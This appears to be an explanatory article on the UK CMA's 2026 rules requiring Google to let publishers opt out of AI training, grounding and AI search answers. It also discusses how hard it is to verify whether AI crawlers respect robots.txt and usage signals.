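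In the UK, Google no longer has a free choice. The CMA imposed binding rules on 3 June 2026, and most of them took effect on 3 December. They apply to AI answers shown to people in the UK. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google has to:

- let publishers withhold pages collected for search from AI training and from grounding, both inside and outside its search engine
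- avoid penalising publishers that do this, for example by ranking them lower
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in its AI search features
- give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in those features

From 3 March 2027, Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages from AI search answers. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google will offer its new controls worldwide, although the CMA can enforce its rules only in the UK.

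Google objected that page-level controls would require constant recrawling, but the CMA said it had seen no evidence of this. Google also argued against separate controls for training and grounding outside search, because publishers could refuse to help build a model while still getting traffic from its answers. The CMA didn't require Google to separate them. So a publisher that wants Gemini to cite its articles but not train on them still can't state that preference through Google-Extended, though the IETF draft would allow it with "train-ai=n, ai-use=y".

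The ban on penalties addresses a serious weakness of voluntary signals. EDRLab reports that dominant search engines claim they would drop a site from their index if it allowed search but refused AI input. The ban stops Google from dropping a publisher for using the UK controls. But some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are now too prominent for them to leave. The CMA expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position and may consider rules on fair payment if they don't.

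Even if a site opts out, Google doesn't have to remove its pages from models already trained on them. It can't pay another company to crawl the site, but it may use open datasets that contain the same pages.

### Whether crawlers comply

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the new shared signal, because the companies hadn't implemented it when they announced it. Some of the evidence about older instructions is indirect. The BBC asks AI companies not to collect its pages, and in the Stanford test of news chatbots, Grok 4 cited the BBC far more often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 did. This suggests some companies respect such requests more than others. The result doesn't prove that Grok's developer ignored the BBC's request, since a chatbot can also find pages through another company's search index.

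Publishers use paywalls as well as robots.txt, according to a workshop report from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). A paywall can stop a crawler that ignores robots.txt requests, but it also keeps out readers and may make pages harder for search engines to index.

Preferences about use are harder to check than preferences about crawling. A publisher can see in its server log that a crawler fetched a page against instructions, if the crawler identifies itself accurately. But the log doesn't record what happens to the page afterwards, so the publisher can't use it to tell whether a company that fetched the page for search later trained a chatbot on it.
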